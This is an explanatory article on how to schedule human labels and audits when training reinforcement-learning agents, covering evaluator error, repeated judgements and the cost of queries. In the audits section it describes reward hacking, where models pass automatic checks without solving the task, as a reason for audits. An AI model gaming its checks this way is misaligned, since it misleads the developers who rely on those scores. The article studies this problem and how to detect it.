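# Scheduling human feedback and audits for reinforcement-learning systems

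## The training loop, and where people enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by attempting it many times and receiving a numerical reward for what it does. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, control robots and answer questions in conversation. For many such tasks nobody can write a formula that computes the right reward, so people have to judge the program's behaviour. A training run produces far more behaviour than people can review, so someone has to decide how many human judgements to pay for, when in the run to collect them, and which behaviour to have judged.

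### How an agent learns

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains the remaining parts with a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, say 65°F. The actions are turning the heater on and off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Physics determines how fast the room warms or cools, which the agent can influence but not control.

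At the start, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings widely. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, until the thermostat heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard formal model of this process, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, and the discount factor sets how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth 0.9 to the tenth power,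 or about 0.35.

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole answer. An episode is one prompt and one answer, usually with a single reward at the end and no discounting.

The algorithm learns only from the reward number. Behaviour that earns a high number becomes more frequent, whether or not the designers intended it. This hardly matters for a thermostat, because the number measures what the designers want. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a household robot that must put things away where its new owners like them and avoid whatever annoys those owners. They argue that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself, and that there may be no true reward function when the standard is taste.

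### Labels: people as the source of the reward

The most direct remedy is to have a person give the reward. Zhang and colleagues describe two families of methods. In one, a trainer watches the agent and gives instant feedback on each decision. In the other, the trainer watches two behaviours and says which is preferable. But it is impractical for people to supply every reward when an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

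Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way around this that later work has largely kept. They trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what the people judging the agent (the evaluators) would say, and let the agent learn from the predictions. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
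2. The system picks pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to an evaluator, who prefers one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared.
3. Ordinary supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

A label is a judgement that the agent or its reward model trains on. The method needs fewer labels because a label given to one pair of clips shapes the predicted reward for all later behaviour that resembles them. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Metz and colleagues stress that comparison is only one option among many. People can also demonstrate a task, correct an action or comment in words.

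To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that turns scores into preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let *a* be the reward model's total score for clip A and *b* its total for clip B. Then

P(evaluator prefers A) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.8. The difference is 1.2, exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, and the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A is 1/1.30, or 77%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.8 also give 77%. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. If the evaluator picks A, the loss is 0.26 and the model changes little. If the evaluator picks B, the loss is 1.46, and the gradient with respect to the score difference is more than three times as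 large in magnitude (0.77 against 0.23). Surprising labels therefore change the reward model most, which is useful when the label is right but harmful when the evaluator has made a mistake.

With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks to perform nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned substantially on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, so an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The evaluators saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment; in the abstract of the conference version, Christiano and colleagues put the share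 at about 0.1%. In the most telling demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no reward function to imitate, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. The evidence from human feedback is weaker than its fame suggests, because each human-feedback curve on the benchmark tasks is a single run, and members of the research team supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks and for the backflip.

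### Audits: people as a check on the reward

Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each, while computing for the same run cost roughly $25. For language models in 2026, Lambert puts the price of one piece of human preference data at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. The two labeling figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a wage calculation for glancing at game clips and the second is a price for comparing written answers.

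Early chat models were still trained on human labels, in stages. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, OpenAI collected human comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to them, and then trained the language model against it. Since late 2024, developers have moved a growing share of training to automatic scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a small program replaces the reward model. It compares the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, or runs code against unit tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the approach prominent, and developers have quickly increased the computing they devote to it.

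Where no such program exists, a second language model can judge the answer. Lambert estimates that each of its judgments costs less than a cent, at least a hundred times cheaper than a person's. Developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for the individual prompt. If a user asks for five museum artifacts from different cultures, the rubric might require that the answer contain exactly five and that no two share a culture. Rubrics let developers automate rewards for open-ended requests that used to need human taste.

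Unit tests, answer checkers, reward models and AI judges are all automatic checks. They differ greatly in quality, but they can be treated alike for scheduling because each can score every episode and each can be wrong. Once an automatic check supplies the reward, a person's verdict can also be used to test whether the score was deserved. An audit is a more reliable check of behaviour that an automatic check has already scored.

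A label provides a judgment about two clips for which the system had no reliable judgment. An audit confirms or overturns an existing score. The developer can then correct the reward for that episode, or count the overturned scores to estimate how often the check that produced them is wrong. The audit's verdict can also be used later as a label to train a better reward model.

Audits would not be essential if cheap checks failed only at random, because random errors tend to average out over thousands of episodes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. A learning algorithm repeats whatever is rewarded, so it will tend to exploit a consistent error. Scoring well on the cheap check without doing the intended task is known as reward hacking. Lambert considers tests and answer checks fairly robust against it. But the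 experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, begin from partly trained models in which about a quarter of the attempts passed the check without solving the problem.

Developers also cannot rely on the training logs to reveal problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, for a given policy, the training record has the same statistical distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, so developers need information from a source other than the check that accepted the answers.

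An audit need not come from a person. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the auditor is a program, such as a problem's full test suite, that takes too much computation to run on every attempt. Much of the research on audits uses programs this way, and it applies only partly to human auditors, because people get tired and change their minds. How much auditing people do at the leading laboratories is not public. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. He also finds that human data has not been fully replaced, and cites work in which a system sends the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI judge. It is reasonable to infer from prices and methods that human effort is moving from labelling towards auditing, but nobody has published a count.

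### What a schedule has to settle

In a hypothetical example, a company is training a warehouse robot to fetch boxes from shelves and set them down at a packing station. Training will last 10,000 episodes, with one fetch in each. A scanner at the station registers every box that arrives, which provides an easy automatic check, but a box of crushed goods scans the same as an intact one. The company has the budget for 600 human judgements during training, and its evaluators are wrong 15% of the time.

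If each of the 600 judgements covers one episode, people will see 6% of the robot's 10,000 episodes. If each judgement instead compares clips from two different episodes, people will see clips from at most 1,200 episodes, or 12%. Either way, about 90 of the judgements will be wrong, and the owners will not know which. Labels and audits also share the same budget. If 400 judgements go to labels and 200 to audits of randomly chosen episodes, each episode has a 2% chance of being audited. If a fault occurs in 100 episodes, auditors will see it about twice.

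The owners must decide how many judgements to buy, which fetches to have judged, and when to ask. The 600 is a ceiling, and a judgement that would not change the training is not worth buying even if there is money for it. Each judgement could go to a typical fetch, a strange one, or one that the scanner passed.

The last question arises because the agent changes while it learns. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the beginning of training, using simulated evaluators that answered from the true score. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned from the agent's clumsy early play, and had captured only part of the true reward by the time that play changed.

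There are three broad ways to decide when to request a human judgement. With a fixed timetable, the owners schedule judgements in advance, for instance one every 16 or 17 episodes, and keep to the schedule whatever the robot does. This makes staffing easy, but a sudden change in the robot's behaviour gets no extra attention. With event-triggered requests, the system monitors some quantity and requests a judgement when it crosses a threshold, perhaps when the scanner's success rate jumps ten points within 200 episodes. Evaluators may then have nothing to do for a week and face a queue the next morning, and a change that doesn't affect the monitored quantity triggers no request. With state-dependent sampling, requests depend on the robot's situation or behaviour. For example, evaluators might judge fetches that involve glassware, or those where a person was standing in the aisle. The same rule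 then determines both when evaluators give judgements and what they judge.

Working systems combine a preset schedule with selecting queries by model disagreement. Christiano and colleagues lowered the rate at which evaluators answered queries along a preset curve, so that it roughly halved when the number of steps doubled. Within that schedule, the researchers chose the pairs of clips on which several separately trained reward models disagreed most.

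## How much one human judgement tells

With evaluators who are wrong 15% of the time, the warehouse company loses about half the value of its 600 judgements, and far more than half when it is looking for something rare. Before it draws up a schedule, it should measure how often its evaluators are wrong and whether their mistakes are random or made by every evaluator on the same cases, because the two kinds of mistake need different treatment.

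### Random error

In the simplest error model, an evaluator watches a fetch and calls it good or bad. Whatever the truth, the answer is wrong with the same probability *e*, independently of every other answer. If a share *p* of the fetches is truly good, the evaluator will call a share *q* good, where

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With *e* at 0.15, a rise of ten points in *p* raises *q* by only seven points, while the sampling noise in *q* stays about the same. To recover *p*, the company has to divide by (1 − 2e), which multiplies the variance of its estimate by 1/(1 − 2e)². A judgement with error rate *e* therefore carries about (1 − 2e)² of the information of a perfect one. At 15% error that is 0.49, so the company's 600 judgements give about as much information as 294 perfect ones.

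| Error rate | Worth of one judgement (perfect = 1) | Judgements needed to match 100 perfect ones | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 123 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 156 | 2.8% |
| 15% | 0.49 | 204 | 6.1% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 400 | 15.6% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 2,500 | 35.2% |

The middle columns apply to questions where both answers are about equally likely. If only 1% of fetches are bad, the same 15% error rate means that the company needs 27 times as many judgements as it would with perfect evaluators, because about 95% of the fetches that its evaluators call bad are actually good. Its 600 judgements are then equivalent to about 22 from perfect evaluators.

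The company can estimate *e* by mixing in fetches whose outcome it already knows. If an evaluator gets 15 out of 100 wrong, the true error rate probably lies between 8% and 22%, so the company would need between 1.4 and 3.2 judgements to replace a perfect one. It can also estimate *e* without knowing the outcomes, by showing the same fetches to two evaluators. Two independent evaluators with error rate *e* disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so the company can calculate *e* from how often they disagree. At 15% error, they disagree on 25.5% of fetches.

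### Judging an item again or buying a new one

If three independent evaluators judge one fetch and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only when at least two of them are. This happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, where e is each evaluator's error rate, or about 6% of the time when e is 15%. But each majority verdict takes three judgements. With 600 judgements, the company can get majority verdicts on 200 fetches, worth about 154 perfect judgements, or single verdicts on 600 fetches, worth 294. When fetches cost nothing, it should therefore have each fetch judged once.

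The answer changes when fetches cost money. A clip from a simulator is almost free, but with a real robot somebody may have to restock the shelf and replace broken goods. By the same arithmetic, three judgements per fetch are the better choice once a new fetch costs more than about 2.5 times as much as a judgement. If the company asks the third evaluator only when the first two disagree, it needs an average of 2.26 judgements per fetch for the same 6% error, and the break-even point falls to about 1.2 times the cost of a judgement.

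*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) examines when to label the same item more than once in ordinary supervised learning with cheap, fallible labellers. According to its abstract, labelling everything several times can help considerably as soon as the unlabelled items cost something to process, and repeating labels for a carefully chosen set of items is generally better. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) adds that when labels are cheap, preparing an item can cost considerably more than having it labelled. Both papers predate deep reinforcement learning, and neither deals with an agent whose behaviour changes while the labels come in.

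As for which items to repeat, a useful formula comes from a method called Advise, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe in their survey. Evaluators mark an action as right or wrong, and each mark is correct with probability *C*. Let Δ be the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action really is right is then

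C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With *C* at 0.85, one "right" mark gives an 85% probability that the action is right, two give 97% and three give 99.5%. Only the difference between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" marks counts, so a vote of two to one leaves the action as doubtful as a single mark did. It therefore makes sense to get another judgement when votes are split, while a third opinion adds little when two evaluators agree on a fetch. Repeating a judgement also makes sense when the company will act on that particular verdict, as when an audit overturns the reward for a fetch.

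### Rare failures

An evaluator who watches for crushed goods will miss failures and wrongly flag good fetches at different rates. Suppose that 1% of fetches crush something, and that the evaluator catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the evaluator watched all 10,000 fetches, the evaluator would flag 80 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 good fetches. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, would be right, even though the evaluator would judge 95% of all fetches correctly.

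If the company uses all 600 judgements on randomly chosen fetches, evaluators will see about six failures, catch about five of them and raise about 30 false alarms. Someone who just counts the flags will put the failure rate at 5.75%. The company can correct this if it knows both error rates. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of fetches flagged, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. This removes the bias, but the estimate still has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the company cannot tell a failure rate of 1% from zero.

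Checking the flagged fetches a second time makes the flags much more accurate. If another independent evaluator with the same error rates judges all 575 and the company keeps only the fetches that both flagged, 64 real failures and about 25 false alarms remain, so 72% of the flags are right. This takes fewer than six extra judgements per hundred fetches. However, the pair catches only 64% of failures, compared with 80% for one evaluator. The 20 failures that the first evaluator passed remain among the 9,425 unflagged fetches.

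Even the 80% catch rate may be too hopeful. Psychologists who study visual search, including Jeremy Wolfe, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect is a problem for airport baggage screeners, but the experiments do not give a figure for people who watch robots. If rarity lowered the catch rate to 50%, only 9% of the flags would be right. A test set in which half the fetches are failures will also overstate evaluators' catch rate, because it keeps them more alert than ordinary work does.

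Fatigue should push in the same direction, though there is little evidence from reinforcement learning. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note that trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as learning went on, and that tiredness is one possible reason. In a hypothetical case where an evaluator is wrong 10% of the time in the first half of a shift and 20% in the second, the average error rate is 15%, but a judgement from the second half carries only 56% as much information as one from the first, for the same wage.

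### Errors that more judgements do not remove

Voting works because independent evaluators seldom make the same mistake. Suppose instead that 5% of the fetches mislead everybody, perhaps because the camera shows only the top of the box. If evaluators also err independently on 10.5% of the other fetches, each is still wrong 15% of the time. A majority of three now errs on about 8% of fetches, and adding more votes can't bring that below 5%. Because everyone agrees on the misleading fetches, a company that infers the error rate from disagreements will get 10% instead of 15%. A reward model trained on these labels will learn that a crushed underside is acceptable, and more labels of the same kind will increase its confidence in that error.

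Some shared errors come from what evaluators expect of the agent, not from the camera. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that trainers may give less praise over time not only because they tire, but also because they grade each action against what the agent usually does. They tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without crossing green ones, and scored every step on a slider from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise and treats. On the first two walks, the dog was either bad (straight through the green), alright (a detour around it) or good (the shortest permitted path). On the third walk, every participant saw the alright dog.

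All three groups were therefore scoring the same first step. People who had seen the bad dog gave it +9.8 on average, people who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3, and people who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation above 20 in each group, and only the group with the bad dog differed significantly from the others. Still, the sign of the average score depended on the agent's past behaviour. In the warehouse, a slow but careful placement might earn praise in the first week and a complaint in the tenth. A reward model trained on the pooled scores would then get opposite labels for the same behaviour, even though no evaluator had made a mistake.

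MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback measures the advantage of an action, which is the action's value minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that situation. If dropping a box is worth 2, placing it slowly 6, and placing it quickly and gently 10, then a slow placement has an advantage of about +4 while the robot nearly always drops boxes, and about −4 once it nearly always places them quickly and gently. Their algorithm, COACH, treats the feedback as an advantage and uses it to adjust the policy directly. They used COACH to train five behaviours on a physical robot.

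This works only if people give that kind of feedback. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with synthetic feedback, the convergence of such algorithms depended critically on the feedback being the type the algorithm assumed. They add that the type can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions the trainer is given. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy because its updates leave out the discount factor. They proved that a variant converges whether the trainer gives rewards, marks actions as right or wrong, or scores each action's advantage. The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer, so they cover differences in what the feedback means but not mistakes in giving it.

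An evaluator's beliefs about the agent also affect comparisons between two clips, even though the evaluator can compare the clips directly without considering the robot's past. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination along a cliff edge or by a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. The right label therefore depends on how well the car will drive after training, which the evaluator can only guess.

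Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such guesses affect labels in a study with a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving, in which one clip was faster and the other more cautious. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. It kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), an effect that Dandekar and colleagues class as small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study is therefore good evidence that showing people opposite videos can make their labels differ, but weaker evidence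 about how evaluators label without priming.

Dandekar and colleagues used simulated labellers in a small grid world with cliffs to test the effect of wrong beliefs about how reliably an agent executes its policy. When the agent executed its policy perfectly, a labeller who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while one who thought the agent acted at random half the time produced 3.47. When the agent did act at random half the time, the labeller who knew this again did better, with −7.36 against −8.45 for one who assumed a perfect agent. But when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, the labeller who assumed no random actions did better, with 3.11 against 1.47 for the one with the correct belief.

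### Simulated evaluators and real ones

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test their algorithms on programs that simulate the evaluator. Many early tests used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with less perfect teachers. Its general teacher chooses between two clips by the Bradley-Terry rule, modified by two constants, β and γ. The first, β, multiplies both clips' scores and sets how rational the teacher is. At 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows without limit its choices approach always picking the higher-scoring clip. The second, γ, sets how much earlier rewards count towards a clip's score. The score is the sum of the clip's true rewards, after each reward is multiplied by γ to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of steps before the end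 of the clip. When γ is 1, all steps count equally.

The benchmark starts with a perfect teacher and adds one flaw at a time. One teacher chooses noisily (β = 1), and another flips 10% of its answers by mistake. A short-sighted teacher (γ = 0.9) gives an event twenty steps before the end of the clip 12% of its proper weight. More labels from that teacher would not help, because it underweights early events every time. A skipping teacher discards a pair when neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour, and an indifferent teacher calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.

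Lee and colleagues ran two algorithms with these teachers on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, ten runs each. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers. On the hard task of walking on four legs, skipping or calling clips equal worked better than always choosing. A schedule should therefore let evaluators decline a question. Both algorithms often did poorly with the teachers that could give wrong answers.

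The information formula implies that a 10% error rate should require no more than about 56% extra labels. A likely reason for the worse result is that the formula assumes a learner that accounts for the error rate, and these reward models did not. The Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as common between similar clips and almost impossible between very different ones. If the scores of two clips differ by 5, it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7%. When someone presses the wrong button anyway, the label's gradient on the score difference is 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. A model that allowed for a 10% slip rate would give that answer a probability of 10.5%, and the gradient would drop to 0.05. This remedy may not work, though. Lee and colleagues found that label smoothing, a related technique that softens every label a little, was ineffective against wrong labels.

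Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied unreliable feedback for language models. Instead of flipping preferences at random, they used small language models as unreliable evaluators of larger ones, on the grounds that errors on complex tasks tend to be systematic. The larger model first learned from flawed example answers written by a small model. It was then trained on the small model's preferences between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO brought little or no improvement on tasks in maths, database code and safe instruction-following, and sometimes made the model worse. It did improve the model on the maths task when the comparisons were perfect.

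They trace the failure to a conflict over how far the model may move. Unreliable comparisons are safe only if a strong penalty keeps the model close to where it started, but the model has to move a long way to unlearn the flaws in the example answers. Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the examples:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train one model on each half.
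2. Let each model write new answers to the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the evaluator to compare each new answer with the old one, and replace the old answer where the new one wins, up to 15% of the examples per round.
4. Train a fresh model on the repaired examples, and repeat.

An evaluator who picks the better answer more than half the time will improve the examples on average, and a bad comparison spoils one example but doesn't directly steer the model. The comparisons are necessary, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without asking an evaluator. The method beat DPO throughout the simulated settings.

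A repeat of the test used online workers, who had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison and made 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. Refinement won again, but the results looked most like the simulations with unreliable examples and reliable comparisons, so time pressure apparently did not make people bad at comparing. The study leaves open whether training with a separate reward model would fail in the same way as DPO.

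Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review by two of them of the literature from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed preference-based algorithms had been validated with human participants other than the authors. Their own study had eight participants, who rated 100 clips each in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. The participants chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 classes, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. Reward models built on these ratings still trained agents almost as well as models built on simulated ratings. Eight people are too few to estimate how common any kind of error is, but their ratings varied in ways that a single simulated teacher's do not.

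An experiment with real participants also tested whether it matters if people are asked for feedback or offer it themselves. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had people sort crates next to a robot in a virtual-reality workshop. After every third crate the robot delivered, one group got a prompt asking whether it had kept enough distance from others. The other group could open the same question whenever they liked. Of the 48 people who finished, the researchers excluded four who had given no feedback, leaving 21 in the first group and 23 in the second.

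The prompted group gave more judgements than the unprompted group, 9.2 per person against 5.2, with no credible difference in mental workload. But 93% of the prompted group's judgements were positive, against 78% of the unprompted group's, and they agreed less closely with what people later said in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and less when one reply dominates. The maximum is 0.37 bits when 93% of answers are positive and 0.76 bits when 78% are. A rough calculation from the averages gives at most 3.4 bits per prompted person and 4.0 per unprompted person, so the unprompted group may have provided more information with fewer judgements.

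I don't think this is a general case against timetables. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the prompt arrived just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have encouraged favourable answers, and that a safety stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always literally "sufficient". The participants came from the researchers' own institutes. The robot followed a standard navigation program, so the study measured what the answers reflected, not what a robot would learn from them.

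### Remedies

Items with known answers are the usual first defence. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants to compare normal driving with a crash into a guardrail and with running a red light, and lost 44% of participants after all their quality checks. Ye and colleagues put three check questions into each batch of 50 comparisons. Three easy questions will expose most people who answer at random, since a guesser passes all three one time in eight. An evaluator with a 15% error rate passes all three 61% of the time, so the questions are useless for estimating an honest evaluator's accuracy. Whoever writes the answer key may also make the same mistakes as the evaluators. If the company's own staff think that a box with an intact top is a good delivery, evaluators who make that mistake will pass the check.

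Repeated items can reveal a different fault, a change in an evaluator's standards. If the company shows an evaluator a clip from the first week again in the tenth, the robot in the clip has not changed, so any change in the verdict must come from the evaluator. With enough such pairs, the company can separate drifting standards from the robot's real progress. Repeats don't reveal errors that an evaluator makes the same way both times, and an evaluator who remembers a striking clip may repeat the earlier verdict from memory.

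Breaks and shorter sessions are meant to reduce fatigue, and they don't fix a bad camera angle or a mistaken belief about the robot. How short a session should be is an open question. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 after rating their clips, and the virtual-reality sessions lasted 15 minutes at most. We can infer little from either result about someone who judges fetches for a whole working day. Rare failures need a different remedy, such as planting failures to keep evaluators watchful. This uses up judgements and may also make people quicker to flag good fetches.

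The company can also model each evaluator's errors separately. When good and bad are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a vote is the natural logarithm of (1 − e)/e, where e is the evaluator's error rate. That is 2.9 for someone who errs 5% of the time, 1.7 at 15% and 0.85 at 30%, so two evaluators at 30% who agree with each other still do not quite outweigh one at 15%. For rare failures, the company needs two figures for each evaluator, a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, and the catch rate is hard to estimate when there are few failures. The weights also go out of date if an evaluator tires or changes standards, and they cannot correct an error that everybody shares.

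To correct evaluators' mistaken beliefs about the agent, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them its known limits or showing them recent episodes before they start. The episodes must be a fair sample, since a selection of the robot's best work would bias the labels. But if people grade against what the robot usually does, as the workers with the virtual dog did, seeing recent episodes also changes their standard. For a company that collects scores instead of comparisons, this means a score from the tenth week is not on the same scale as one from the first, and the company needs its repeated clips to measure the shift.

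## Whether another judgement is worth its cost

A judgement has value only if it might change what happens afterwards. If an evaluator confirms for the hundredth time that the warehouse robot handles books well, the verdict may be reliable, but it won't change how the robot handles books. To decide whether to buy a judgement, the company has to compare its price with the improvement it expects in later fetches.

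### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) formalises this comparison. At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward for it. Seeing the reward incurs a fixed query cost, *c*. The agent earns the reward either way, and its goal is to maximise total reward minus total query costs. If the robot crushes a box without seeing the reward, the loss still lowers its total, but the robot learns nothing from it.

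The model assumes that a verdict arrives immediately and that the agent can request one only for the action it has just taken. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a person on call is itself expensive, and that an agent that acts much faster than people can't get immediate verdicts.

The value of information is the agent's expected return with a judgement minus its expected return without it. Suppose the robot has a familiar side grip, A, which is worth 0.5 per fetch. A new top grip, B, is worth 0.8 if it leaves the goods intact and 0.1 if it crushes them, and the two cases are equally likely. On average B is worth 0.45, so without further information the robot should use A.

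A perfect verdict on B would show whether B is better than A. Half the time it would be, and the robot would switch to B and earn 0.8 per fetch. Otherwise the robot would stay with A and earn 0.5. The average is 0.65, a gain of 0.15 per fetch over always using A. If a judgement costs as much as 3 units of reward, it is worthwhile only if more than 20 fetches remain.

If evaluators are wrong 15% of the time, a favourable verdict raises the chance that B is safe to 85%, and B's expected return is then 0.695. After an unfavourable verdict, the robot uses A. The average return is 0.5975, so the gain falls to 0.0975 per fetch, and at least 31 fetches must remain for the judgement to be worthwhile. Trying B so that evaluators can judge it also lowers the return by 0.05 on average, which raises the minimum to 32 fetches.

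A judgement that is worth a great deal at the start of a run of 10,000 fetches is worth nothing near the end. Waiting 1,000 fetches before requesting the perfect verdict would forgo 150 units of reward to postpone a cost of 3 units.

### Why nobody calculates the answer exactly

The example is easy because one verdict decides everything. In general the agent has to consider what it would do after each possible verdict, including whether it would request another. This is already impractical in a multi-armed bandit, the simplest problem of its kind, in which the agent faces the same *K* options in every round. If each option either succeeds or fails, the agent's belief about it depends on two counts, its successes and its failures. With *K* options and *n* rounds, the number of possible combinations of counts grows as n^(2K). For two grips and 10,000 fetches that is about 10^16, and a third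 grip raises it to 10^24.

Looking only one judgement ahead simplifies the calculation, but it can make the agent stop asking too soon. Suppose the company gives grip B only a 10% chance of being safe. One favourable verdict from an evaluator with a 15% error rate would raise that to 39%, and B would still look worse than A. Because no single verdict can change the choice, a one-step calculation gives a judgement zero value, however long the run. Two favourable verdicts would raise the chance to 78% and make B the better grip. Buying one judgement, and a second if the first is favourable, is worthwhile if at least about 300 fetches remain.

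Krueger and colleagues show that the best schedule in a bandit is to query for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If the agent skips a query in one round, it enters the next with the same information and less time to use what a query would reveal, so a query that wasn't worth its cost before can't be worth it now. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) extends the result to queries whose cost depends on the action.

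The argument holds only if the options stay the same. A robot in training keeps producing behaviour that nobody has judged. For the same reason, collecting every label at the start failed for Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent.

A rough calculation shows how many judgements a long run justifies when the options are hard to tell apart. Suppose the agent buys *m* judgements and then commits to one option for *T* rounds. Its estimates are off by about 1/√m, so it may lose about T/√m by choosing wrongly. The total cost, cm + T/√m, is smallest when

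m = (T / 2c)^(2/3)

It is therefore worth buying four times as many judgements for a run eight times as long, but only a quarter as many if each judgement costs eight times as much. At this *m*, the total cost grows in proportion to c^(1/3)T^(2/3). Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. When observing rewards is free, the loss grows only as the square root of *T*.

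### Rules of thumb

Krueger and colleagues proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic for bandits. The agent estimates how many judgements in a row it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best, and multiplies that number by *c* to get a cost. It also estimates how much reward it would lose by committing to the option it currently estimates to be best for the rest of the run. It keeps querying while the cost is less than this expected loss times an adjustable constant, α. With a perfect evaluator and α equal to 1, the heuristic gives the same threshold of 20 fetches for grip B.

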